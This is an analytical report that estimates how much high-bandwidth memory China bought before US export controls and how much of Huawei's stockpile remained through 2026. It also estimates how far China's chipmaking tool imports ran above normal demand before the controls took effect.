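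The forecast came before most of Samsung's difficulties with Nvidia in 2024, so the actual share of older memory was probably higher. But Samsung did shift toward newer products, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung eyes chip recovery in Q2 with its improved HBM3E* (2025) reported that Samsung's HBM3E shipments overtook its HBM3 shipments in the fourth quarter. This shift is probably the best reason to doubt that Samsung sold China 7 million HBM2E stacks that quarter. The count would be easier to believe if some of the stacks were HBM3, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, describes the Samsung memory China stockpiled as largely eight-die HBM2E.

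### Revenue and price

Grunewald and Akula value the 7 million stacks at over $1 billion, which implies a price of roughly $150 each, or a little over $9 per gigabyte for a 16-gigabyte stack. They based this value on the count, so it doesn't confirm the count, but it does allow the count to be compared with Samsung's revenue.

Epoch AI estimates that the world HBM market was worth $2.5 billion, $3.5 billion, $4.9 billion and $7.5 billion in the four quarters of 2024. It bases these figures on SK Hynix's and Micron's revenue and estimates of their market shares, and is more confident in the annual total than in any one quarter. ChannelNews put SK Hynix's share at about 52 percent, which leaves about 48 percent for Samsung and Micron together. If Samsung had 40 percent, its HBM revenue in the fourth quarter was about $3 billion. Seven million stacks at $150 each would be $1.05 billion, or 35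 percent of that revenue. This is plausible, since Samsung already got 20 to 30 percent of its HBM revenue from China.

Accounts conflict on how fast Samsung's HBM revenue grew that quarter. The Korea Times' *Samsung earnings sink amid slow transition to AI chips* (2025) reported that it was 1.9 times that of the previous quarter. Korea JoongAng Daily, covering the same investor call, reported that it was 1.9 times that of a year earlier. A near-doubling in one quarter would be consistent with a rush of Chinese orders, but the same growth over a year would be unremarkable in this market.

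If The Korea Times is right, the revenue figures yield a separate estimate of the Chinese purchases:

1. Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter was $3 billion divided by 1.9, or about $1.6 billion.
2. If China accounted for 20 to 30 percent of this, other customers paid $1.1 to $1.3 billion.
3. If sales to those customers grew as fast as the world market, by 53 percent, they came to $1.7 to $1.9 billion in the fourth quarter.
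4. The remaining $1.1 to $1.3 billion came from China.

For January to September, the same shares give Chinese sales of $0.8 to $1.2 billion. The number of stacks then depends on the price.

| Assumed price per stack | January–September 2024 | October–December 2024 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 5.3–8.0 million | 7.1–8.7 million | 12.4–16.7 million |
| $200 | 4.0–6.0 million | 5.3–6.5 million | 9.3–12.5 million |
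| $250 | 3.2–4.8 million | 4.3–5.2 million | 7.4–10.0 million |
| SemiAnalysis's count for Samsung, on the quarterly reading | 4.4 million | 7.0 million | 11.4 million |

SemiAnalysis's total of 11.4 million stacks fits a price of about $200 per stack. Its split between the two periods fits less well, because it would mean Chinese buyers paid less per stack in the final rush than earlier, when buyers facing a deadline usually pay more. The revenue figures therefore suggest that purchases were spread more evenly over the year.

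The fourth-quarter estimate depends heavily on step 3. If Samsung's sales to other customers doubled as it shipped more HBM3E, only $0.5 to $0.8 billion is left for China, or 2.4 to 3.9 million stacks at $200. The revenue figures also limit the price. At $250, 7 million stacks would cost $1.75 billion, and Samsung's sales to everyone else would have stayed roughly flat in a quarter when the world market grew by half. So if the count of 7 million is right, the price was probably $200 or less.

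Samsung's comments to investors don't suggest a windfall in December. The Korea Times reported that HBM revenue was "slightly lower" than the company had expected, partly because of geopolitical issues. An unplanned $1 billion sale in December should have pushed revenue well above expectations. If Chinese orders had been building since the autumn, Samsung would have included them in its forecast. Samsung also expected weaker HBM sales in early 2025, citing the export controls, so it was evidently losing important customers.

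Samsung's total sales in China are much less useful for this estimate. The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) reported that they rose from 42.2 trillion won in 2023 to 64.93 trillion in 2024, and that analysts widely attributed the increase to HBM stockpiling. The increase is worth about $16 billion, but 11.4 million stacks at $200 each cost $2.3 billion, or 14 percent of that. HBM could explain the whole increase only if each stack cost about $1,400. TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix saw strong growth in China in 2024* (2025) instead credited Chinese consumer subsidies and a recovering memory market, which must account for most of the increase.

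### Korean export records

Monthly export data could show whether the rush took place mainly in December. Korean customs data group HBM with memory for phones under "multi-chip packages." KED Global's *SK Hynix's HBM exports plummet, now susceptible to seasonal demand* (2025) reported that from December 2024 to January 2025, exports in this category fell by 62.3 percent from Samsung's plants and by 29.8 percent, to $1.29 billion, from SK Hynix's. Both companies had fewer working days in January, but exports fell about twice as sharply at Samsung, which sold far more HBM to China.

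SK Hynix can serve as a rough comparison. If Samsung's ordinary exports had fallen by 29.8 percent, as SK Hynix's did, then about 46 percent of Samsung's December exports came from business that disappeared in January. For that share to include 7 million stacks at $150 each, Samsung's multi-chip exports in December must have been at least $2.3 billion. SK Hynix, the leading HBM maker, exported about $1.8 billion. Samsung may have exported more because the category includes phone memory, but $2.3 billion would still be a lot. If Samsung instead spread the 7 million stacks evenly over the quarter, its December exports needed to be only about $0.8 billion.

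Anyone with the dollar value of Samsung's December exports could use it to test the one-month claim. The comparison with SK Hynix is imperfect because Samsung had another reason for a weak January, when its major customers were delaying orders until its improved HBM3E was ready. The destination in customs records may also be misleading, since memory sold through a distributor for Greater China could have gone to Taiwan or Hong Kong first.

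South Korea's total chip exports are too large to reveal China's HBM purchases. SemiMedia's *South Korea's 2024 chip exports surge 43.9%* (2025) puts chip exports at $14.5 billion in December 2024, a record month, so a $1 billion sale would be only 7 percent of the total. Mobile World Live's *Korea chip sales to China plunge* (2025) reported that chip exports to China fell 22.5 percent year on year in January and 31.8 percent in February, or roughly $1.6 billion and $1.9 billion, and linked the declines to the HBM ban. Even if China bought 30 percent of Samsung's HBM in the first half of 2024, it spent only about $120 million a month, so losing those sales would account for less than a tenth of either decline.

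### Repeated figures and rival estimates

Many articles repeat the SemiAnalysis numbers, which can make the numbers look better supported than they are. The Korea Times attributed its figure of 13 million stacks to SemiAnalysis in April 2025. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* repeated the September breakdown. Grunewald and Akula write that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung in the nine months before the rule was announced, in addition to the 7 million afterwards. The 6 million is the 13 million total minus the 7 million, not a separate finding. Grunewald and Akula also attribute to Samsung the 1.6 million stacks that Patel and colleagues attribute to other suppliers and routes.

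These articles should count as one estimate. The Reuters report is separate evidence because it came out eight months before SemiAnalysis's first count and relied on its own sources. Samsung's statements to investors and the Korean export data are also separate, although neither includes a number of stacks. CSIS wrote that Chinese firms had been able to acquire "massive volumes of HBM" before the December rule, but it gave no figure.

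No other organisation appears to have published its own count of what China bought before the ban. The closest figure is Epoch AI's 2026 estimate that Huawei's remaining Samsung stockpile, together with memory smuggled in 2025, could supply about 430,000 more Ascend 910C accelerators. This estimate covers what was left after a year of production, so using it to check a count of the original purchases also requires an estimate of how much memory Huawei used.

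### A range for the purchases

Chinese firms probably bought between 7 and 15 million stacks from all suppliers in 2024, most likely 10 to 12 million. The chance that the true number falls within the wider range is perhaps three in four. The low end is based on a 20 percent Chinese share of Samsung's HBM revenue and a price of $250 a stack, and the high end on a share near 30 percent and a price close to $150. SemiAnalysis's figure of 13 million is within the range, somewhat above the middle.

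China almost certainly bought millions of stacks. Even assuming a 20 percent share and a price of $300 per stack, Samsung's revenue in the first half of 2024 implies sales of 1.6 million. The estimate of 7 million for the final rush is much less certain. Samsung probably sold China between 3 and 8 million stacks from October to December, but it is unlikely to have shipped 7 million in December alone. The estimate of 1.6 million from other suppliers and routes has the least support, because it can't be checked against any output, revenue or export figure.

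Uncertainty about the price widens the range more than any other factor. One reliable contract price for HBM2E sold to China in late 2024 would narrow it more than another article repeating the 13 million figure. The range covers all purchases during the year, including memory that Huawei put into accelerators within months, so the stockpile at the start of 2025 was smaller than the total.

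## Working out how much of the memory stockpile is left

Outsiders have to estimate what is left of China's HBM stockpile by subtraction. They start with the stacks bought before the ban, add any that arrived later, and subtract those that Huawei used or lost and those that went to other firms. This is a mass balance, and for Huawei it can be written as:

R = B + I − O − (n₁A₁ + n₂A₂ + …) / y

R is the number of stacks Huawei has left. B is the number China bought before the ban, I is the number that reached Huawei afterwards, and O is the number that went to other Chinese firms. A is the number of accelerators Huawei made of each model, and n is the number of stacks in each accelerator. The last term, y, is the packaging yield, the share of packages that work once the memory is attached. Yield matters because a failed package usually ruins all the stacks in it.

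### Stacks per accelerator

The eight stacks in an Ascend 910C serve two processor dies in the same package, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on one of Huawei's large AI systems. Thirteen million stacks would therefore be enough for about 1.6 million packages, the same figure Patel and colleagues give.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used Huawei's technical documents to work out how many memory stacks each version of the older 910B has. Three versions have 64 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,600 GB/s. Each HBM2E stack provides 16 gigabytes and about 410 GB/s, so both figures imply four stacks. A fourth version, the 910B4, has half the memory and bandwidth, and so two stacks.

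Four memory stacks per 910B is the best number for a general estimate. *Ascend to Science* (2026), a study of Huawei's chips for scientific computing, lists the same memory capacity and bandwidth for a 910B as for each of the two dies in a 910C. This fits with TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), which describes the 910C as two 910Bs joined by advanced packaging. If a quarter of all 910Bs were the two-stack version, Huawei would have used about 0.3 million fewer stacks than estimated below.

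### A first calculation

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The table treats all the others as 910Bs.

| Year and model | Units shipped | Stacks per unit | Stacks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 910B | 507,000 | 4 | 2.0 million |
| 2025, 910B | 152,000 | 4 | 0.6 million |
| 2025, 910C | 653,000 | 8 | 5.2 million |
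| Total | 1,312,000 | | 7.9 million |

The 2024 chips were probably almost all 910Bs, since TrendForce dates mass production of the 910C to the first quarter of 2025.

If China bought 13 million stacks, about 5.1 million should have been left at the end of 2025, enough for 640,000 more 910Cs. But Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year. They also wrote that, with enough memory, Huawei could have shipped 1,175,000 accelerators in 2025 instead of 805,000. The extra 370,000 would have needed at most 3 million stacks, well under 5.1 million, so either the simple calculation leaves something out or one of its inputs is wrong.

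### What could close the gap

Packaging losses probably explain a large part of the gap. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80 percent, at which Huawei would have used 9.8 million stacks to ship these accelerators instead of 7.9 million, reducing the remainder to 3.2 million. The yield would have to be about 60 percent for packaging losses to explain the whole gap. The true loss depends on when the packaging firm finds the defects, because it loses no stacks if it discards a bad processor die before attaching any memory.

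Other Chinese buyers could account for a similar amount. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the stacks went to Huawei, which leaves 2.6 million for everyone else. Patel and colleagues don't say that every Chinese customer passed its memory on to Huawei, and companies such as Baidu were designing their own AI chips. Under both of Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei's remaining stock falls to 0.6 million stacks, and the prediction that Huawei would run out looks reasonable.

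Epoch AI itself gets a much larger remainder, enough for 280,000 910Cs at the start of 2026. Its calculation can be reproduced from its stated inputs:

1. Huawei received 80 percent of 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. It made 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. At a yield of 80 percent, making them used 7.6 million stacks.
4. The remaining 2.8 million can supply 280,000 910Cs, at ten stacks for each one that works.

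The two estimates differ mainly because they treat 2024 differently. Epoch AI subtracts only the accelerators made late in the year, because it assumes that China built up the whole stockpile in the last few months. The first calculation subtracts every accelerator shipped in 2024. Neither approach is quite right, since Chinese firms were already buying heavily early in the year, but some of the accelerators shipped in the spring must have contained memory bought in 2023. Without a starting date for the SemiAnalysis count, nobody can match purchases to use exactly.

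Some of the stacks may also have been of a generation that the 910B and 910C can't use. Huawei's original 910 used HBM2, according to CSET, while the 910B was designed for HBM2E. If a tenth of the 13 million stacks were unusable in the newer chips, 1.3 million would be in storage but unavailable for production. Reuters' sources said in 2024 that purchases were mostly HBM2E, so the unusable share is unlikely to be much larger.

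The balance also counts memory stacks in assembly or testing as remaining, though Huawei couldn't use them for anything else. In 2025 Huawei shipped an average of about 54,000 910Cs each month, containing 435,000 stacks. If assembly and testing took two months, roughly 0.9 million stacks had left the warehouse but were not yet in a shipped accelerator.

Huawei could also be keeping a reserve. It might want spare accelerators for existing customers, because chips fail. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) notes that HBM failures are the most common cause of AI chip failures. But there is little reason to hold HBM2E for long. Epoch AI points out that the smaller version of Huawei's new 950DT needs four 24-gigabyte stacks, so the old 16-gigabyte ones don't fit. A large voluntary reserve is also hard to explain if memory limited output in 2025.

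The original stockpile may have been smaller than 13 million stacks. If China bought 11 million, in the middle of the most likely range, and Huawei got 80 percent of them, Huawei had 8.8 million. The accelerators in the table needed 9.8 million at an 80 percent yield. Huawei would have run out before the end of 2025 unless it had older stock, received smuggled memory, or lost fewer packages than assumed.

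The balance can also be used to check the estimate of purchases. The accelerators shipped in 2025 contain 5.8 million stacks, and making them at an 80 percent yield would have taken 7.3 million. Only a small part of that can have come from Chinese factories. So if the shipment figures are right, Huawei must have had several million foreign stacks at the start of the year, however many it used in 2024. This makes the bottom of the 7 to 15 million range look unlikely. But the check isn't fully independent, because SemiAnalysis produced both the shipment figures and the count of purchases.

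### Processor dies from TSMC

Huawei needed processor dies as well as memory. Patel and colleagues write that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, in violation of export controls. A 910B uses one die and four stacks of memory, and a 910C uses twice as many of each. The 2.9 million dies could therefore use 11.6 million stacks, close to the whole reported stockpile.

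Whichever is scarcer, dies or memory, determines how fast the other is used. If China's SMIC could supply only 500,000 good dies a year (an invented figure), Huawei would have used 2 million stacks a year, and 13 million would have lasted six and a half years. With the TSMC dies, it could use the memory much faster. The accelerators shipped in 2024 and 2025 contain just under 2 million dies, and making them took about 2.5 million, including those lost in packaging, so the TSMC dies alone could have covered both years.

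An estimate that leaves out the TSMC dies will put Huawei's output too low and its remaining memory too high. Patel and colleagues reject a reported output of 200,000 Ascend chips as far too low, partly because they count those dies. If Huawei had made only 200,000 910Cs in 2025, it would have used just 1.6 million stacks in them, and more than 9 million would remain under the first calculation.

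The research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found TSMC-made dies and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). This confirms that foreign HBM stacks went into finished accelerators, and that not all of them were Samsung's. A few samples can't show how many 910Cs contained each company's parts.

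Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, but expected SMIC to have enough capacity by then to replace them. A shortage of dies was therefore unlikely to make the memory last much longer.

### The stock at the start of 2026

The table shows how much the remainder depends on the assumptions. "All shipments" means the 1.3 million accelerators shipped in 2024 and 2025, and "Epoch AI's output" means the 910,000 that Epoch AI subtracts.

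| Stacks bought | Huawei's share | Accelerators subtracted | Packaging yield | Stacks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 100% | All shipments | 100% | 5.1 million |
| 13 million | 100% | All shipments | 80% | 3.2 million |
| 13 million | 80% | All shipments | 80% | 0.6 million |
| 13 million | 80% | Epoch AI's output | 80% | 2.8 million |
| 11 million | 80% | Epoch AI's output | 80% | 1.2 million |

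None of these rows includes memory smuggled in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used enough smuggled memory that year to leave another 1.5 million stacks in the stockpile, enough for 150,000 910Cs. That would raise the last two rows to 4.3 million and 2.7 million. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It converted distributors' unexplained revenue into memory at $15 per gigabyte, so if buyers paid three times as much, the 1.5 million would fall to 0.5 million. Epoch AI also assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, but doesn't explain how that would work in a 910C designed for HBM2E.

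Huawei probably entered 2026 with between 0.5 and 4 million usable foreign stacks, most likely about 2 million. At ten stacks per working 910C, 2 million would supply 200,000 accelerators, or less than four months' production at the 2025 rate.

### Testing the forecast against 2026

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 if no memory was smuggled in, and fewer than a million without more foreign HBM. The total seems to have risen instead. Epoch AI gives a median estimate of 1.5 million units for 2026 and cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship the same number. But half of these are a new model, the 950PR, which Epoch AI thinks contains no HBM.

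| Memory source in Epoch AI's model for 2026 | Accelerator | Units | HBM stacks in finished units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old stockpile, including what smuggling saved in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 3.4 million |
| Chinese HBM makers | 950DT | 240,000 | 1.0 million |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 0.3 million |
| Slower memory, not HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | None |

Without the 950PR, Huawei would make about 750,000 accelerators, slightly fewer than in 2025. They would contain about 4.7 million stacks, compared with 5.8 million the year before. So the forecast of a memory shortage is fairly accurate in this model, though the stockpile lasts into 2026 instead of running out in 2025. Patel and colleagues underestimated substitution. They considered slower memory unsuitable for large-scale use of leading AI models, but Huawei built the 950PR for the stage in which a model reads a request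 before answering it, which needs less bandwidth.

Prices are a more direct sign of scarcity, though a noisy one. A September Reuters report, published in The Standard as *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), cited three unnamed people who said Chinese AI chipmakers had sharply raised their prices. Two of them said the price of a 910C board had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000, and that of the 950PR from roughly 60,000 to more than 80,000. Two also said quotes for the 950DT had risen 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. The sources blamed the increases on the cost of HBM.

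The companies didn't confirm this. Huawei did not respond to Reuters, and its rival Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had released no news of a price rise, according to Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* (2026). HBM also can't be the whole explanation if Epoch AI is right that the 950PR has none, because the 950PR's price rose by about a third, compared with about 22 percent for the 910C. Ordinary memory was also getting much more expensive. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT's average DRAM price rose by 57 to 68 percent in each of three consecutive quarters up to early 2026.

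The 910C price is the most relevant to the stockpile because the 910C is the model that uses the old HBM2E. Customers could still buy it in September, so Huawei either had memory left or was selling boards it had already finished, but the price is not enough to tell which.

### Why new supply makes the estimate worse

In 2025 nearly every Ascend accelerator contained foreign memory, so each shipment gave some evidence of how much of the stockpile had been used. From 2026 a new accelerator could contain memory from a Chinese factory, the grey market or the old stock. Any error in estimating how much memory came from either of the first two sources produces an equal error in the estimate of what remains.

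CXMT's production is the largest of these. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would use nearly 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. They put its yield for eight-die HBM3 at about 35 percent for the dies and 70 percent for stacking, or roughly 25 percent overall. With the 580 dies per wafer assumed earlier for HBM2E, each wafer produces about 18 good stacks.

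If the increase is steady and it takes five months to turn a wafer into a finished accelerator, as Epoch AI assumes, about 110,000 wafers count towards 2026. They would produce 2 million stacks, the same number that Patel and colleagues forecast a year earlier. Counting wafers in the month they start raises the figure to 3.7 million. Keeping the five-month delay but assuming a 40 percent yield gives 3.2 million. Zakaria cites experts who thought CXMT's HBM3 yield wouldn't pass 40 percent until the second half of 2026.

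The actual figure may well be below 2 million. In late November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. CXMT's HBM3E was reportedly in risk production, meaning small runs made before the process is fully proven. CXMT also has good commercial reasons to make ordinary DRAM instead. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary DRAM earned it a higher margin and yielded more than three times as many bits per wafer, and that its share prospectus didn't mention HBM. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) reported that CXMT made a quarterly profit of 54.4 billion yuan, so it had little financial need to hurry into HBM.

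Grey-market supply is harder to estimate. Reuters' sources said that Chinese chipmakers increasingly relied on it, and Wang and colleagues believed in June 2026 that foreign HBM3 was still reaching China. Epoch AI estimates that the supply for 2026 is enough for 80,000 950DTs, but nobody has published a count based on the memory itself. Huawei may also be competing with Cambricon for the same stacks, since Wallstreetcn cites a broker's report that Cambricon's new 690 chip uses HBM3.

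Huawei's own-brand memory is also hard to count because the company hasn't said who makes it. Huawei says the 950PR uses HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0, and describes both as its own HBM. Epoch AI thinks HiBL is closer to the memory used in phones, in which case it doesn't belong in a count of HBM. HiZQ may come from CXMT, since Wang and colleagues expect the two companies to have a custom design. Adding CXMT's output to Huawei's own HBM could therefore count the same stacks twice. The Huawei name also doesn't rule out foreign dies inside the stacks.

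Estimates of CXMT's output are uncertain by more than a million stacks, a large error when only about 2 million were left in the stockpile. Counting each generation of memory separately avoids much of this uncertainty, because the HBM2E count excludes CXMT's HBM3 and the memory in the 950 series. The main unknown for HBM2E is how many 910Cs Huawei made in 2026. Taking apart recently made 910Cs could also help, since markings on the parts may show when the memory was made. If Huawei kept making 910Cs at the 2025 rate, it probably used up the stockpile during 2026. But a million leftover stacks would supply only 100,000 accelerators, about 7 percent of Huawei's estimated output for the year, which is too few to detect from shipment figures.

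### Did the stockpile defeat the control?

The stockpile may have cancelled much of the control's early effect. Huawei's shipments rose by 59 percent in the first year of the ban. Even if CXMT had used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM throughout 2025, at the yields above it would have made only 1.1 million stacks, less than a fifth of what Huawei's accelerators contained. The rest had to come from the stockpile or from smuggling. Without those two sources, Huawei could have made perhaps 130,000 910Cs that year, and it would have had less time to design a product around slower memory.

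The stockpile may only have postponed a shortage. Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but only about 300,000 with Chinese memory. They also note that during trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for more lithography tools or access to TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output of computing power could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

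Both readings can be right because they mostly describe different years. The first fits 2025 very well. The evidence for the second comes mainly from 2026, and the global shortage of HBM is another explanation for some of it. Chinese chipmakers would have faced higher prices that year even without export controls. Micron's chief executive expected tight memory supply to last beyond 2027, according to Wallstreetcn.

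The best evidence that the export control itself limited China's supply is the gap between Chinese and foreign prices. Reuters' sources said that grey-market HBM typically cost several times what buyers outside China paid. A worldwide shortage raises prices for everyone, but it doesn't explain why Chinese buyers paid so much more.

How much the delay helped China depends on how soon CXMT can replace foreign supply. If CXMT reaches the 55,000 wafers a month that Wang and colleagues expect by the end of 2027, it could make about 7 million stacks that year even at a 25 percent yield. That is more than Huawei's accelerators contained in 2025, so the stockpile would have covered most of the time China needed to replace foreign supply at that level. CXMT's output would still be far below the 40 million stacks needed for 5 million 910Cs. If CXMT is a year or two late, Huawei will have to depend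 on smuggled memory and slower substitutes for longer. Downing reported that no Chinese maker had reached volume production by late November, which makes CXMT more likely to be late.

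## Separating stockpiling from ordinary demand in chipmaking tool imports

Chinese chipmakers would have bought a lot of foreign equipment even if nobody had expected export controls, because they were building new plants and Chinese toolmakers couldn't supply most of the machines. The number of tools imported before a control is therefore a poor measure of stockpiling. A better measure is how much imports exceeded what buyers would have bought had they expected no control. For the first seven months of 2024, common methods give estimates of this excess from zero to $8 billion.

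### The import figures

| Period | China's imports of chipmaking tools | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2023 | Nearly $5 billion | Up 70% on a year earlier |
| October 2023 | $4.3 billion | $2.4 billion in October 2022 |
| All of 2023 | Almost $40 billion | Up 14% on 2022 |
| January–July 2024 | $25.9 billion | $18 billion in 2023 and $21.6 billion in 2022 |
| All of 2025 | About $51.1 billion | $10.7 billion in 2016 |

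The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Chinese customs data reported in the press. Mobile World Live published the January–July figures, citing Bloomberg. The 2025 total comes from an NBC News report, *A US bill seeks to ban exports of DUV lithography tech* (Perlo, 2026), and may not cover exactly the same goods. The international customs heading for chipmaking machines also includes machines for making flat-panel displays, as well as parts, so analysts can get different totals from the same records.

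The 2023 surge came in the last five months of the year. In the first seven months, imports were 17 percent lower than a year earlier. The full-year total of almost $40 billion was 14 percent more than in 2022, which implies a 2022 total of about $35 billion. Subtracting the first seven months of each year leaves about $13.5 billion for August to December 2022 and $22 billion for the same months of 2023, a rise of roughly 60 percent.

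The June–July figure doesn't fit the others well. A 70 percent rise to nearly $5 billion implies imports of about $1.5 billion a month in June and July 2022, but imports averaged $3.1 billion a month from January to July that year. Either those two months were unusually weak or the figure covers fewer types of machine. It is still evidence that imports rose just before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect, but adding it to the other figures could be misleading.

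ASML's sales suggest that Chinese purchases of chipmaking tools fell in 2026, at least for lithography machines, which the Dutch company makes. China's share of ASML's system sales was 41 percent in 2024, 33 percent in 2025, and 19 and 14 percent in the first two quarters of 2026, according to *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that in October ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its total sales for the year.

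### Calculating excess imports

The calculation itself is a subtraction:

E = M − C

E is the excess, M is what China imported in the period, and C is what it would have imported if it had not expected export controls. M comes from customs data. Nobody can observe C, so E depends mostly on how C is estimated. These are five ways to estimate C for January to July 2024, when M was $25.9 billion.

| Basis for normal imports | C | Excess |
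|---|---|---|
| Same months of 2023 | $18.0 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Average of the same months in 2022 and 2023 | $19.8 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Same months of 2022 | $21.6 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Steady growth from 2016 to 2025, about 19% a year | $25.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Monthly rate of August–December 2023 | About $31 billion | About −$5 billion |

Comparing tool imports with 2023 is a bad way to measure stockpiling, because it counts the recovery from a slump as stockpiling. *Tech War or Phony War?* (Fuller, 2023) describes how sales by the big American toolmakers dropped for nearly three quarters after the US controls of October 2022, then recovered. News reports use this comparison most often because journalists usually compare a figure with the year before.

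The first seven months of 2022 are a better basis, because most of these imports arrived before news of wider US controls on tools emerged that July. They probably still understate normal imports, since toolmakers were short of machines that year and Chinese investment was growing. The trend could overstate normal imports, because it treats 2025 as a normal year, although buyers may have been stockpiling then too. The excess for these seven months was therefore probably between $0.8 billion and $4.3 billion, or 3 to 17 percent of imports.

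The last row can't measure normal demand, because stockpiling is also suspected in late 2023. It does show that imports had slowed by the time the press reported a 44 percent surge.

It is worth publishing the excess imports calculated against at least two comparison years. A single figure is close to useless if its comparison year isn't stated.

### Other reasons for the rise

New plants for mature chips, the older kinds used in cars and appliances, explain a good part of the growth in tool imports. Fuller describes a Chinese plan to dominate the market for these chips, partly because electric vehicles need many of them. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, spent $2.3 billion on new capacity and equipment in the second quarter of 2024, which was $0.5 billion, or 30 percent, more than a year earlier.

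But new plants and stockpiling partly overlap as explanations, because a company that fears losing access to tools may build a plant two years early. Its machines go straight into production, so none sit in storage, but the expected control still caused the purchase. Excess imports include such machines but a count of uninstalled tools doesn't, so the two measures can differ widely even when both are correct.

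Late deliveries matter most for lithography. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying that Chinese customers had placed most of that year's orders in 2022 and that ASML had filled "significantly less than 50 percent" of their demand over two years. In a hypothetical case where Chinese firms ordered 100 machines in 2022 and received 40 that year and 60 the next, imports would rise from 40 to 60 without any new orders. ASML also attributed part of its high 2024 shipments to this backlog.

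The remedy is to date purchases by when they were ordered instead of when they arrived. Orders placed before the signal date can't be a response to that signal. The test is still imperfect, since a firm ordering Dutch machines in November 2022 had just seen Washington restrict American ones and could guess that Dutch restrictions would follow.

Weak demand elsewhere affected both deliveries to China and China's share of toolmakers' sales. Wennink said other customers were postponing their orders, which freed machines for China. In the first half of 2024, spending on chip plants and equipment fell by 9.8 percent worldwide, according to the industry association SEMI. Over the year to the second quarter, China's share of ASML's sales rose from 24 to 49 percent, and its share of sales at Lam Research, an American maker of etching tools, rose from 26 to 39 percent. These shares can mislead, because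 a rise from 24 to 49 percent could happen without any increase in sales to China if sales elsewhere fell by two-thirds.

Unlike China's share of a toolmaker's sales, the value of sales to China does not rise just because demand elsewhere is weak. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, sold 80 percent more to China in April to June 2024 than a year earlier, and China's share of its sales rose from 39.3 to 50 percent. Its sales to everyone else therefore grew by about 17 percent, so weak demand elsewhere did not cause the increase in China's share.

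Customs totals also include tools imported by foreign companies' plants in China, but these plants probably explain little of the increase up to 2024. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on sales to China by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that the toolmakers it studied earned most of their 2024 Chinese revenue from state-owned enterprises. Between 2022 and 2024, these enterprises' share of worldwide revenue more than doubled at every toolmaker in the study.

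Toolmakers have also moved production, which distorts import figures for individual countries. Shipments to China from Singapore and Malaysia grew in 2025 and 2026. American toolmakers have large factories in both, so a machine that once counted as an import from the United States may now count as one from Malaysia. Imports from Malaysia would then surge, and the drop in imports from the United States might be mistaken for evidence that the controls had worked, even though the total for all countries would not change.

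### Signs of stockpiling

The most familiar sign of stockpiling is a cluster of purchases just before a deadline. Fuller attributes part of the jump in tool imports in the third quarter of 2023 to last-minute buying of Japanese and Dutch tools before those countries' controls took full effect. But he also found heavy buying from Applied Materials and Lam Research, whose tools had been under US controls since October 2022. Those purchases look more like a recovery under what he calls loose licensing.

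October's imports are hard to explain as a rush to beat a deadline. The Japanese and Dutch controls were already in force, and the first clear report of new US rules came only on 2 October, too late for buyers to order a large machine and receive it that month. Some Dutch machines may have arrived under licences, and other deliveries were probably running late.

A better test compares imports of tools that a control will cover with imports of similar tools that it won't. Suppose imports of the covered tools rise from $100 million to $180 million while imports of the others rise from $100 million to $130 million. New plants and late deliveries should affect both groups, so stockpiling would account for about $50 million of the $80 million rise. The test fails if buyers also stockpile uncovered tools because they expect controls on those next. This seems to have happened with lithography. Chinese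 purchases of an older Dutch model, the NXT:1980i, sped up after the Netherlands announced limits on its more advanced machines in 2023.

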